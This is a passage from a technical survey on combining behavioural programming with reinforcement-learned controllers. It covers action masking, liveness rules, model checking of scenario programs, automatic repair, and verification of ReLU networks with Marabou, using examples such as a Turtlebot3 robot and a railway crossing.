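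However, letting a robot break rules can sometimes be useful. A Turtlebot3 might be in a dead end whose only exit is 30° to its right, and turn left by mistake. With strict blocking, it can't turn right until it has moved forward. It can keep turning left, but reaching the exit that way takes 11 turns in all, and the 180° rule stops it after eight. Both turns are then blocked, so it can only move forward, into the wall. A robot that has learned the same rules as costs can turn right and drive out, breaking the rules only once or twice.

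That is a good reason to teach preferences about efficiency through training, but a rule such as "never drive into a wall" should not be flexible.

### Rules that need a memory

However well it is trained, the Turtlebot3's network may also break the back-and-forth rule, because none of its nine inputs records the robot's last move. The rule allows a right turn after a forward move but forbids it after a left turn. If the nine inputs are the same in both cases, the network has to give the same output, which may be wrong in one of them.

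The penalty then looks random to the agent. Suppose that the robot reaches a certain position after a left turn half of the time and after a forward move the other half. If the penalty for a violation is 0.4, turning right in that position is penalised by 0.2 on average. The agent becomes too willing to turn right when the turn is forbidden and too reluctant when it is permitted.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next, which is called the *Markov property*. A rule that depends on past events breaks this assumption unless the state includes the relevant history. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the 2025 version, using the example of a rule against turning left four times in a row, and leave it to future work.

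Yet the robot did learn to stop turning back and forth, so the network must have done this without the missing information. It could follow a stricter rule that needs no memory, such as only ever turning left. But if the target is 30° to the robot's right, the robot then has to make 11 left turns to face it, which breaks the 180° rule. A better policy chooses the direction of each turn from the position of the target and the obstacles, so that a left turn rarely leads to a position where it would choose right. This should usually work, but it can fail where the readings change abruptly, for instance when a turn reveals an obstacle that the sensor had missed.

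Aurora has the same gap. Its network receives latency and packet statistics for the last few intervals, which contain only indirect traces of its own rate changes. A simple policy could again keep the rule without counting, by raising the rate less often. If a sender raised its rate at 15% of steps, chosen at random, the chance of three increases in a row would be 0.15³, or 0.34%, which is the figure Yerushalmi's team measured. Their agent could therefore have reached 0.34% without learning to stop after two increases, though the match doesn't prove that it did. A policy of rare, large increases would also be quite different from what the rule's author intended.

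The remedy is to give the network the information that the scenarios have. The back-and-forth rule needs only one extra input, for the last move. The 180° rule also needs the number of turns so far, and Aurora's rule needs a count of recent increases. More generally, the designer can feed the scenarios' variables to the network. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (2024) describes a network that takes this kind of input and learns to choose events in a behavioural program for a railway crossing.

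Extra inputs make the network larger and give training more situations to cover. If the inputs come from the scenarios, the behavioural program also has to keep running after training to supply them, so its engine might as well block forbidden actions too. The training would still be useful, since a network that has learned the rules will seldom need correcting. When an action is blocked, the network's second choice should also be better than that of a network trained without the rules, because it has been trained to choose alternatives to forbidden actions.

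## What if the policy can choose only events the program allows?

A behavioural program can remove forbidden actions from a learned policy's choices, whereas training with penalties leaves every action available but penalises some. The program determines which events may happen next, and the policy serves as its event selection mechanism, picking one of the enabled events. An ordinary engine picks at random or by priorities that a programmer chose, as in the Taki strategies of Ashrov and colleagues, and a learned policy would replace those priorities.

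### One step with a penalty and with a mask

The usual technique is *action masking*. A policy network gives each action a score z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

With a mask, the sum runs over the enabled actions only, and every other action has probability 0.

Suppose the Turtlebot3 has just turned left, so the rule against back-and-forth rotation forbids a right turn. Without a mask, the network's probabilities are 0.5 for right, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for forward.

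| | Penalty of 0.4 | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of turning right | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of turning left | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of driving forward | 20% | 40% |
| Effect of the rule | If the robot turns right, it loses 0.4 and training makes that turn slightly less likely | The robot cannot turn right |

The masked robot obeys the rule from the first step of training, when its network's weights are still random. But the network doesn't learn the rule from the mask. A masked score has no effect on the probabilities, so the training update never lowers it directly, and "right" may still have the highest score when training ends. The engine therefore has to run whenever the controller does, as with overrides.

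Masking has an advantage over adding overrides to a network that is already trained. With masking, the network learns to choose among the permitted events, so the system no longer relies on a second choice that training barely affected.

### Learning in live sequence charts

The idea goes back to 2011, when Eitan and Harel's *Adaptive Behavioral Programming* added rewards to live sequence charts. Programmers could then specify what a system should try to do, as well as what it must and must not do. In one chart, a robot earns 3 points for collecting a can it has detected and taking it to the garbage. In another, it loses 1 point for making three moves without charging.

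Their program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from choosing event a in state s, where s combines the current positions of the scenarios. After each event, a method called SARSA corrects the estimate. In its basic form the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the event that the engine picks there. Eitan and Harel set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. The engine considers only enabled events and picks those with higher estimates more often. At their settings, an event whose estimate is 3.5 points higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

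The number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of scenarios. They therefore gave each scenario that hands out rewards its own table, and had the engine add up the estimates for each enabled event. They compared three ways of deciding what a table covers:

- **Full learning** uses the positions of all scenarios.
- **Egocentric learning** uses only the scenario's own position.
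- **Perceptual learning** also includes the scenarios it depends on, for instance because they block events it requests. The program discovers these dependencies as it runs.

In one test, a simulated robot on a 3×3 grid had to fetch a tomato and a cabbage, wash them, mix them and serve the salad for 10 points. It lost 1 point for each move with an empty tank and 1 point for each wet tile it crossed. Egocentric learning did best for the first thousand or so moves because it soon learned to save fuel, but it never learned to deliver salads properly. Perceptual learning quickly found the best policy. Full learning was slow, and its performance fell most when the researchers made tiles wet partway through.

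In tic-tac-toe, perceptual learning becomes the same as full learning, so it has no such advantage. A completed line ends the game and interrupts every other scenario, so each scenario depends on all the others.

### A simulated soccer player

Elyasaf, Sadon and colleagues (2019) added neural networks to the combination in *Using Behavioural Programming with Solver, Context, and Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built four controllers for a modelling challenge from MDETools, a simulated 240-second match between one red and one blue player. A player can move, spin, hold the ball by suction and shoot it. A player who holds the ball for more than 10 seconds is frozen for 5 seconds.

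The first controller was a simple BPjs program. The second used a constraint solver, which let the team reuse scenarios from the previous year's challenge. The third tied scenarios to context, so a general scenario such as "go to a target" could serve several purposes. In the fourth, which added deep reinforcement learning, the programmer gives abstract instructions and the player learns to follow them. The team reports that a short training session was enough.

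This result is about how easily a programmer can instruct the player, and gives little information about how well it plays. The blue opponent moves at random in the challenge's default evaluation, so even a high score would not require much skill.

### How BPpy turns a program into a training environment

Yaacov connected BPpy to Gymnasium, a standard interface through which Python learning algorithms receive observations and rewards and send back actions. In this setup the behavioural program is the environment, whereas in the penalty experiment with Aurora the program ran beside a network simulator.

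By default, the agent observes the synchronisation point each scenario has reached. Programmers can also include the scenarios' variables, such as counters, which gives a network the kind of memory that the Turtlebot3's nine inputs lacked.

A programmer sets rewards by attaching a parameter called localReward to individual declarations. After each step, the environment adds up the rewards on all the current declarations. A scenario that stays paused contributes its reward again, so a small negative value acts as a penalty for each step. BPpy's *Learning a BProgram as a gym environment* uses this in a version of the bath program with five pours of each kind. The hot scenario contributes -0.01 per step until it has finished, and then contributes 1.

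The valid actions are the events that some scenario requests and none blocks. BPpy calculates this list at each step, and an algorithm that supports masking, such as Maskable PPO, chooses only from it. If an algorithm without masking picks a blocked event, BPpy ends the episode with a reward of 0 instead of triggering the event. The rule still holds, but the policy can have an incentive to pick blocked events. Once the bath program can no longer complete its five hot pours, each further cold pour reduces the reward by 0.01, so the policy does better by picking a blocked event to end the episode.

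### The pancake maker

Yaacov and colleagues tested learned event selection on a program that mixes pancake batter. One scenario requests n portions of dry mixture, and another requests n portions of wet mixture. A dry portion raises the thickness by 1 and a wet one lowers it by 1. A third scenario keeps the thickness between −b and b to protect the mixer.

The blueberries go in once, and they burst if they go in too early or if the batter is too thick. One scenario blocks adding them until 75% of the portions are in the bowl, and another blocks adding them unless the thickness is below 0.

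Every order of mixing ends with equal amounts of both mixtures and a thickness of 0, which counts as too thick for the blueberries, so they have to go in earlier, during the last quarter of the mixing. Suppose n is 4 and the engine alternates between dry and wet, starting with dry. The thickness goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. It never falls below 0, so the blueberries are never added, even though no scenario has broken a rule.

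Yaacov's team assigned a reward of −0.0001 to the declaration that requests the blueberries and a reward of 1 to the next declaration. They then trained a network with Maskable PPO until it produced a correct run. They compared this with explicit synthesis, which searches the program's states for a correct run. The ranges below cover four values of b, from 25 to 100.

| Portions of each mixture (n) | Time, learning | Time, synthesis | Memory, learning | Memory, synthesis |
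|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17–19 s | 123–163 s | 1.79 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 300 | 16–20 s | 312–339 s | 1.79 GB | 0.08–0.09 GB |
| 400 | 16–18 s | 555–591 s | 1.79 GB | 0.11–0.12 GB |
| 500 | 15–19 s | 873–927 s | 1.79 GB | 0.15–0.16 GB |

Synthesis time grew roughly with the square of n, while learning time hardly changed. The team attributes the steady learning time to the network staying the same size, since larger values of n and b do not add variables. Synthesis always needed far less memory and, on this trend, would be faster for n below about 70.

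The task, however, was to find one valid run, which is easy. The rules treat the two mixtures symmetrically, so the batter is thin at the 75% mark in nearly half of all random runs. An engine that picks among enabled events at random will then almost certainly add the blueberries soon. A few random runs would probably have produced a valid one, without training or exhaustive search. A person could also write one by starting with a wet portion, alternating the two mixtures, and adding the blueberries as soon as the program allows it.

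The comparison also does not show that the network could handle a delay, such as the dry mixture not being ready on time. Yaacov's team give such delays as a reason for wanting flexible programs. They also report early results in which a policy that allows many valid runs converged after a short training time.

Their game on a grid of bits is better evidence that learning helps. The grid starts as a chessboard of ones and zeros, an opponent flips random rows and columns, and the agent tries to get as many ones as possible on the grid at once. The team compared PPO with a greedy strategy that always picks the row or column with the most bits to turn on. PPO matched the greedy strategy on a 3×3 grid and beat it on the 4×4, 5×5 and 6×6 grids, where planning ahead helped.

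### Stating that something must eventually happen

The blueberry scenario requests an event, but a request doesn't guarantee that the event will happen. In *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, Tom Yaacov, Achiya Elyasaf and Gera Weiss add a way to specify that it must. A scenario can mark a declaration as *must-finish*, meaning that the scenario may not stay at that declaration forever. A run is *live* if no scenario reaches a point after which it is always in a must-finish state.

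The main example extends the railway crossing. Passenger trains may approach at any time, at least three freight trains and three maintenance trains must approach, and a maintenance train must come between any two freight trains. The program requests three freight and three maintenance trains. If all three maintenance trains come first, only one freight train can follow, and after that only passenger trains approach, forever. The hot and cold water program had the same problem, but it stopped, whereas here the passenger trains keep the program running, so it never reaches a deadlock.

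The three researchers first tried to repair the program by hand. Model checking showed that passenger trains could starve the freight line, so they added a scenario that forced other trains in between. The new scenario caused a deadlock once the other trains had all passed. A later repair made each type of train approach once in each of the first three rounds. It met every requirement but ruled out harmless runs, such as one that starts with two passenger trains.

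With must-finish marks, the engine can enforce the requirement itself. One exact method builds the program's full graph of states and finds the states from which every scenario can still keep leaving its must-finish states. The engine then avoids any event that leads out of this set. It could still send passenger trains forever without leaving the set, so it picks at random among the remaining events. The probability of never picking a needed freight train is then zero.

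The other exact method uses rewards. Entering a must-finish state costs 1 and leaving it pays 1, so the total so far is −1 while the task is unfinished and 0 otherwise. Let Q*(s, e) be the best discounted future reward after picking event e in state s. The engine allows e only if

(rewards so far) + Q*(s, e) > −1.

Suppose only the freight requirement has a must-finish mark, γ is 0.9, and one maintenance train has already come. Counting only approaching trains, with F for freight and M for maintenance, the next choice looks like this:

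| Next train | Quickest way to finish | Q* | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | then M, F, M, F | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | −0.34 | yes |
| Passenger | then F, M, F, M, F | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | −0.41 | yes |
| Maintenance | none: only two freight trains can still pass | 0 | −1 | no |

The engine picks at random among all the allowed events instead of always picking the one with the highest value, so it keeps the choices that the hand-made repair removed. Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss prove that this method allows every live run, and that the runs it produces are live with probability 1.

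### When the program is too large to explore

Both exact methods require the whole graph of states, so for larger programs the three researchers train a network with Maskable PPO instead and give up the guarantee. They tested this on a version of the crossing with up to 300 trains per line and four maintenance lines. The number of states ranged from about 3,000 to an estimated 11.6 billion, and the largest graph was far too big to build in 200 GB of memory. The median training time was between 0.4 and 35 seconds and did not follow the number of states.

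As with the pancakes, training only had to produce one valid run. The task is also easier than the number of states suggests. With a single maintenance line, a policy always succeeds if it sends a freight train whenever the program allows one, and a network can learn to do this without learning much about the rest of the program.

The researchers tested the exact methods on 20 boards of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes to target squares and cannot pull them back. A legal push can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner. When a single requirement called for all the boxes to be on targets at the same time, the graph method was slightly faster. With a separate requirement for each box, the graph method slowed down, while the reward method hardly did. But in that case the reward method added up the rewards of all the requirements, a shortcut the researchers have not proved correct.

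They also added random noise to the Q* values, to imitate the errors of a learned estimate, and counted the runs that avoided getting stuck. The shortcut lost very little accuracy compared with the single requirement. This is encouraging for approximate methods, but a trained network's errors, unlike random noise, may be concentrated in situations that were rare in training.

They also checked whether must-finish marks can express the requirements engineers usually write. They expressed all 18 liveness patterns in a standard collection of 55 specification patterns as short scenarios, and confirmed these with a model checker.

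### What a mask cannot rule out

A mask removes only the events that scenarios block at the current step, so it can allow an event that is harmless at first but disastrous two steps later. For example, if a Turtlebot3 turns the wrong way in a dead end, a mask would trap it there, just as strict blocking would.

A must-finish mark on "reach the target" could prevent the first wrong turn, but the engine would need the positions of the walls. The exact methods also assume that the engine picks every event. This is reasonable for a batter mixer or a Sokoban player, but a robot's surroundings also change in ways it did not choose.

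BPpy's version of the frozen lake, a common exercise in reinforcement learning, shows the difference between the agent's actions and their effects. The agent picks a direction on a 4×4 grid, and the ice randomly carries it that way or to either side. One hole is diagonally next to the starting corner. From the square above this hole, going left or right puts the agent in the hole half the time, because the edge of the board rules out one of the three possible slides. Going down does so a third of the time. Only going up, towards the edge, is safe. But the program allows all four directions, so a mask doesn't protect the agent.

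If a scenario blocked the event of sliding into the hole, it would change the simulated ice but leave a robot on real ice in as much danger as before. To protect the robot, the scenario has to block left, right and down on that square, so its author must first work out where each action can lead.

Even a rule about the program's own events may be looser than its author intended. In the printed pancake code, adding a portion and updating the thickness are separate events, and the blueberry rule reads the thickness only after the update. If a dry portion brings the batter from −1 back to 0 after the 75% mark, the blueberries can still be added before the update, although the batter is already too thick. The mask works as designed, but the rule is still using the old thickness.

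The policy also has to choose from BPpy's numbered list of actions, which doesn't suit a controller with a real-valued output. Masking Aurora would require either dividing its rate changes into steps or using a policy that can choose a value within the range the scenarios allow.

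## What can be proved about the rules?

A program can get stuck even when every scenario in it is correct, as the bath program did when it ran out of cold pours. A model checker explores all the states a program can reach, and either finds one where the program gets stuck or proves that there is none. These proofs are about the rules and don't depend on the network's weights, because O_DNN, the scenario that represents the network, may pick any output.

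### How a checker explores a program

In *Model-Checking Behavioral Programs*, Harel, Lampert and colleagues (2011) built a checker that runs the scenarios' own Java code, so nobody has to translate the program first. A state of the program is the list of its scenarios' states at a synchronisation point. The checker treats everything a scenario does between two synchronisation points as a single step, because scenarios affect one another only through events. This reduces the number of states, but the number can still grow very quickly. Ten scenarios with four states each have up to 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million.

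BPjs, the JavaScript tool, explores the states by depth-first search. It follows one enabled event after another until it reaches a state it has already visited, then backs up and tries the events it skipped. It checks every new state for deadlock and failed assertions, as Bar-Sinai and colleagues describe.

Assertions can express forbidden sequences of events. To check that two hot pours never follow each other, a programmer adds a scenario that waits for HOT, then waits for any event, and fails an assertion if that event is HOT again. The scenario doesn't request or block any events, so it doesn't change what the program does. If the checker finds a bad state, it returns the events that led there, called a *counterexample*. If it explores every reachable state without finding a bad one, the property is proved.

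Liveness needs a different search, since no single state violates it. The programmer marks a state as "hot" if something good is still due, and the checker looks for a loop of only hot states. The passenger trains that could keep a freight train waiting forever would create such a loop. The must-finish marks in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* build on this idea.

Harel's team used their checker to write a program for tic-tac-toe. They started with the rules of the game and a scenario for default moves, which requests squares in a fixed order, and added a scenario that could make any legal move for the opponent. The checker found a game that the program lost. They then added a scenario to stop the opponent from completing a line. The checker returned the same game, because the new scenario had a lower priority than the default moves. After six failed checks and five added scenarios, the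 seventh check proved that the program never loses.

### Two rules that block both outputs

Katz shows that the two override rules for his toy network can deadlock when they run together. The forcing rule requires y₂ whenever x₁ is positive and x₂ is below x₁, and the counting rule blocks y₂ for one decision after the network has chosen it three times in a row.

The rules only distinguish inputs that meet the forcing condition from inputs that don't, so two inputs are enough for the check. Each time, the sensor can request either (2, 1), which meets the condition, or (0, 1), which doesn't.

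O_DNN has two states, one for waiting for an input and one for requesting outputs. The forcing rule also has two, idle and active. The counting rule has eight, because for each count from 0 to 3 it has one state before an input and one after. That gives 2 · 2 · 8 = 32 combinations, but the program can reach only 12. In four of these, one per count, it is waiting for an input. In the other eight it is about to pick an output, and each count occurs once with the forcing rule idle and once with it active.

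One of the 12 is a deadlock. The program reaches it if the input (2, 1) keeps repeating:

| Evaluation | Input | Count of y₂ so far | Forcing rule blocks | Counting rule blocks | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | y₁ | nothing | y₂ |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | y₁ | nothing | y₂ |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 2 | y₁ | nothing | y₂ |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 3 | y₁ | y₂ | none |

Katz writes that three such inputs cause the deadlock, but the scenario he draws blocks y₂ only after three y₂ events, so the program deadlocks at the fourth input. The counterexample is the sequence (2, 1), y₂, (2, 1), y₂, (2, 1), y₂, (2, 1).

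If the first three inputs are (0, 1), the toy network itself picks y₂ each time, and a single (2, 1) is then enough to cause the same deadlock. A programmer who read only the first counterexample and made an exception for four (2, 1) inputs in a row would not fix this case, so Katz recommends running the checker again after every repair.

The checker can't determine which rule should take priority. If the forcing rule prevents an accident, it should take priority over the counting rule. At a count of three, the counting rule can check the new input and block y₂ only if the forcing condition doesn't hold. If the condition holds, the counting rule allows y₂ and leaves the count at three. The repaired program again has 12 reachable states, each with an enabled event.

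Before the repair, the counting rule guaranteed that y₂ never occurred more than three times in a row. Now y₂ can repeat for as long as (2, 1) keeps arriving, and a checker looking for hot loops would report this. The counting rule also contains a copy of the forcing rule's condition, so the deadlock can return if someone later widens the forcing rule without updating the copy.

### What the proof covers when a network makes the choices

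O_DNN stands in for the network, as the any-legal-move scenario stood in for the tic-tac-toe opponent. The checker tries every output that no scenario blocks, and the real network's choice is always among them. So if the checker proves that the program never deadlocks, or that y₁ never follows an input that meets the forcing condition, the result holds for this network, even after retraining, and for any other with the same set of possible outputs.

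A reported violation is weaker evidence, because the checker may have reached it through a choice the real network never makes. Suppose we replace the counting rule with one that blocks y₂ for one decision after each y₁, and the only inputs are (0, 1) and (2, 1). The forcing rule requires y₂ at (2, 1), so the checker will report a deadlock after the sequence (0, 1), y₁, (2, 1). But the toy network picks y₂ at (0, 1), so y₁ never occurs and the program never gets stuck.

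Katz's deadlock isn't a false alarm of this kind. When (2, 1) repeats, the forcing rule determines every output, so no network could avoid the deadlock. Even a false alarm is usually worth fixing, because the next version of the network may make the choice that leads to deadlock. The alternative is to prove that the current network never makes that choice, which requires examining its weights.

By the same reasoning, even if the checker finds that a good outcome is possible, for instance that a waiting job can start, the network may never take the path that leads there. A proof applies to the real system only if it covers all the paths.

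Proofs also differ in what they assume about how the engine selects events. A check that tries every enabled event holds for any selection mechanism. The tic-tac-toe proof took the scenarios' priorities into account, so it would no longer apply if someone changed the priorities or switched to random selection.

### The world outside the program

As with the frozen lake, a scenario can block an event that nobody can block in reality. In the railway crossing example from Elyasaf and colleagues, a scenario blocks the train from entering until the barriers are down, so a checker would easily prove that no train enters before then. But the proof applies to a real crossing only if something else, such as a signal and a driver who obeys it, keeps the train out.

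Katz avoids this by forbidding scenarios to block input events. But a proof about inputs and outputs may still not guarantee safe behaviour. Suppose a rule stops the Turtlebot3 from driving forward when its front distance reading is below 20 centimetres. The checker can prove that the program never picks "forward" after such a reading, but not that the robot never hits a wall, because the sensor may miss an obstacle or the robot may travel further than expected in one step.

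To prove anything about collisions, the programmer has to add scenarios that represent the robot's movement and the walls, and the proof is only as reliable as those scenarios. Leaving them out also produces false alarms, because the sensor can request any input at any time. For example, the checker may report a deadlock that occurs only if the target is straight ahead at one moment and behind the robot at the next. A scenario that allows only plausible changes would remove this counterexample, but if it rules out something that can happen, it may cause the checker to miss a real fault.

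### Listing states or encoding them

BPjs uses an *explicit* checker, which visits states one at a time, while BPpy's *symbolic* checker represents many states at once. BPpy turns the scenarios into separate modules and passes them to an existing checker, which computes their combinations.

The symbolic checker has two modes. One uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs that can describe a large set of states by a condition on a few variables. The other, bounded model checking, encodes a fixed number of steps as one large logical formula and uses a solver to search for a violation, so it proves nothing about later steps.

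Yaacov and colleagues compared the checkers on programs that met their specifications, so that each checker had to search the whole space. The water programs below have three cold scenarios instead of one. In the dining philosophers problem, each person around a table shares one fork with each neighbour and needs both forks to eat.

| Program | Events | States | BPpy, BDDs | BPjs | BPpy, bounded |
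|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, 30 portions | 4 | 11,437 | 3.9 s | 398.8 s | 5.4 s |
| Water, 90 portions | 4 | 519,151 | 7.4 s | over 1 hour | 121.5 s |
| Six philosophers | 36 | 30,862 | over 1 hour | 56.8 s | 8.0 s |
| Nine philosophers | 54 | 3,299,501 | over 1 hour | out of memory | 11.2 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 69,502 | over 1 hour | 1,852 s | 26.1 s |

The BDD checker handled the water program's half a million states in 7.4 seconds but failed on the dining philosophers program, which has 31,000. Yaacov's team attribute this to the number of events. Each event adds a variable to every module that may request or block it, and a condition to the engine's rule. Most of the water program's states come from a few long counters that only four events can change, and a BDD can describe those compactly. Each philosopher has few states, but 36 events connect the philosophers with their neighbours'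 forks, and the BDD probably has to record most of the combinations separately.

The number of states doesn't fully explain BPjs's times either. BPjs took seven times as long on the smaller water program as on the six philosophers, although the water program has about a third as many states.

Override programs may well have many events, because each possible input needs one. For the DeepRM rule that blocks empty slots, five slots can be full or empty in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Adding the six outputs makes 38 events, slightly more than the six philosophers have. Yet a program with only O_DNN, the sensor and this rule has 33 reachable states. In one it waits for an input, and each of the others corresponds to an input that may have arrived. An explicit checker would finish almost at once, so it is the natural first choice for a small set of rules. The symbolic checker becomes attractive when the rules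 contain long counters.

Yaacov's team have not yet extended the symbolic checker to events that carry numbers. Until they do, a programmer who wants to check Katz's rules with it has to reduce the inputs to a few representative cases, such as (2, 1) and (0, 1), and make sure that no rule distinguishes between inputs represented by the same case.

Finding a fault can be much quicker than proving there is none. Bar-Sinai and colleagues gave BPjs a version of the dining philosophers problem that can deadlock because every philosopher picks up the right-hand fork first. BPjs found a deadlock among 30 philosophers in about four seconds, but ran out of memory on the proof for nine philosophers.

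### Calculating probabilities

Some rules are meant to hold only with high probability. Yaacov's team added a declaration, *choice*, that lets a scenario pick a value at random according to listed probabilities. BPpy translates the program into the language of PRISM, a tool for analysing random systems, and another tool, Storm, calculates the exact probability of an outcome.

The translation keeps random choices separate from choices that the program leaves open. This would suit a learned controller, because the programmer could give a sensor's errors a probability and leave the network's choices open. The result would be a range of probabilities that covers every possible network. Suppose a robot faces a wall for ten decisions, a rule blocks "forward" whenever the sensor detects the wall, and the sensor misses it 1% of the time, independently at each decision. The probability that the robot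 drives into the wall ranges from 0, for a network that always turns, to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, for a network that always prefers to go forward.

Yaacov's team tested the method on puzzles instead. One program simulates a six-sided die with coin tosses. Three tosses have eight possible results, so the program accepts six and keeps tossing after the other two. The tossing could go on forever, but the checker returned the correct probability of 0.1667 for each face in about a third of a second, including translation time.

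The method didn't scale well on the Monty Hall problem, in which a host opens doors without prizes before the contestant makes a final choice. With ten doors and one prize, the calculation took less than a second when the host opened one door and about 11 minutes when he opened four. When he opened five, the translation took over an hour and Storm then exceeded its two-hour limit. When he opened six, the translation itself exceeded two hours. The team suspect that the different orders of opening doors create many paths that never merge. A controller whose rules depend on a long history could have the same problem.

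### Proving one scenario at a time

Each new scenario can multiply the number of combined states, and with it the work of checking them. In *On Composing and Proving the Correctness of Reactive Behavior*, Harel, Kantor and colleagues write a formula describing what each scenario requests and blocks, then check each scenario separately against its own formula, so the state counts are added instead of multiplied. The constraint solver Z3 then proves that the formulas together imply the property they want.

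In a small example, one scenario blocks an event except at times divisible by 3, and another blocks it except at times divisible by 7. Together they allow it only at multiples of 21. A checker that explores the combined scenarios must visit 21 states, whereas separate checks visit 3 and 7, plus one state for the scenario that requests the event. The solver Z3 can then combine the separate results using arithmetic, and larger numbers hardly slow it down.

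In another test, a particle moves on a 41 × 41 grid while four scenarios block it from different areas. The team proved that it never reaches the edge:

| | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks plus Z3 | 1,698 | 164 s |
| All scenarios together | 119,385 | 426 s |

The number of states fell by a factor of 70, but the time fell by a factor of only 2.6. Z3 took 0.03 seconds. The four blocking scenarios, which have 17 states in total, took nearly all the remaining time because the team checked each one against moves to all 1,681 points of the grid.

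Z3 was less dependable on other problems. On a much larger grid, with one constraint left out so that the particle could escape, it didn't finish in a reasonable time. On a job scheduler, its running time grew exponentially with the number of processes. The method also requires someone to find the right formula for each scenario, which is the difficult part of many proofs.

A simple convention can be enough to keep override rules free of deadlock. A DeepRM program can't deadlock if no scenario blocks "pass". A programmer can check this one scenario at a time, without Z3, and adding a rule doesn't require rechecking the old ones. The same convention would have prevented Katz's deadlock, but his rules can't follow it because the toy network has only two outputs and each rule needs to block one of them.

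### Repairing a program automatically

A counterexample can also be used to repair the program. *Non-Intrusive Repair of Reactive Programs* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that collects all the runs leading to a bad state and writes a new scenario, a *patch*, for each. The patch waits for the events of the bad run in order and blocks the last one that the program controls. If the run diverges at any point, the patch ends without blocking anything.

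The tool also treats a state as bad if every event from it leads to a bad state, so that its patches don't create new deadlocks. The team prove that a patch leaves all other runs unchanged. Programs with loops may have infinitely many bad runs, so their patches follow a graph of the paths to the bad state instead of a single sequence.

They tested the tool on tic-tac-toe, after removing the scenarios that stop an opponent from threatening two lines at once. The tool added 26 patches, and the checker confirmed that the program no longer lost. The original program had achieved this with only three hand-written scenarios. A patch records which move to avoid after certain other moves but not the reason, so a program with many patches could become as hard to maintain as the Python checks that Katz wanted to replace.

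*Non-Intrusive Repair of Safety and Liveness Violations in Reactive Programs* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to liveness. It divides hot states into *hot-escapable* states, from which the program can ensure the good event happens by blocking other events, and *hot-trap* states, from which no blocking can ensure it. The tool adds ordinary patches to keep the program out of hot-trap states. In a hot-escapable state, a patch occasionally, at random, blocks every event except those that lead towards the good one. Katz later used this random blocking in his liveness rules. The repair leaves most harmless runs unchanged, and the repaired program meets the requirement with probability 1.

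Neither method can repair Katz's deadlock. A patch can block only events the program controls, here y₁ and y₂, and it can't remove another scenario's block. When (2, 1) arrives four times in a row, y₂ is the only enabled output at each of the first three decisions, so blocking it would cause the deadlock sooner. Someone therefore has to decide which of the two rules matters more.

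## What can be proved about the trained network?

Model checking the scenarios gives results that hold for any network, but it can't show that a particular network obeys a rule without an engine to enforce it. Researchers check this with network verifiers, which analyse the network's weights.

### What a verification query contains

A query has three parts: the network N, a condition P on its inputs, and a condition Q on its outputs. Q is the negation of the property the network should have. The verifier searches for an input x for which both P(x) and Q(N(x)) hold, and there are three possible outcomes:

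- **SAT** (short for "satisfiable"): such an input exists. The verifier returns it as a counterexample to the property.
- **UNSAT**: no such input exists, so the property holds for every input that satisfies P.
- **Timeout**: the verifier ran out of time, and the question stays open.

Corsi's team explain this with a toy network whose output should not exceed 40, so the verifier searches for an input that produces a higher output. The input (2, 3) produces 48, so the answer is SAT. Testing might have found the same input by luck, but no number of tests could have established UNSAT, because the network accepts infinitely many inputs.

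A similar query about the Turtlebot3, in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), checked whether the robot can drive into an obstacle straight ahead when it has room to turn. P limits the front distance reading to between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres and the other six readings to between 20 centimetres and a metre, with the target in any direction. Q is that "forward" scores higher than both turns. A robot that drives forward in such a position hits the obstacle within two steps.

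### How the solver deals with ReLU

A ReLU network would be easy to analyse without the ReLUs, because everything else is linear. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

A quick method is to calculate a range for each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this method puts the output between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to settle the question, because the calculation doesn't account for a and b never both being 1. Splitting the problem into cases does settle it. If x is zero or more, then a = x, b = 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows an output above 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT.

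Each case is a linear problem, but n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The robot networks that Amir's team checked have 32 hidden neurons, so each can produce more than four billion cases.

Most of the work described here uses a solver called Marabou. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a reimplementation of an older method, Reluplex, with its own engine for linear problems. In outline, the solver first looks for values that satisfy the linear conditions, ignoring the ReLU conditions. If these values also satisfy the ReLU conditions, it has found a violation. If they don't, it tries to correct them, and it splits a neuron into its two cases only when corrections fail. Range calculations remove many cases beforehand, since a neuron whose sum is positive for every allowed input has only one case.

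Marabou is sound and complete, meaning that its answers are correct and that, given unlimited time and memory, it would always reach one. But the general verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case.

### Chaining copies of the network

A single evaluation of the network can't show whether a sender eventually lowers its rate. Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, whiRL, checks runs of k steps by joining k copies of the network into one large network. Each copy receives the state at one step of the run, in order. P requires the run to begin in an allowed starting state and each later state to be a possible successor of the one before.

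For a safety property, Q is that at least one state in the run is bad. For a liveness property, Q is that no state is good and the last state repeats an earlier one, so the run can loop forever. Marabou then checks the whole chain as one query. UNSAT rules out violations only in runs of up to k steps.

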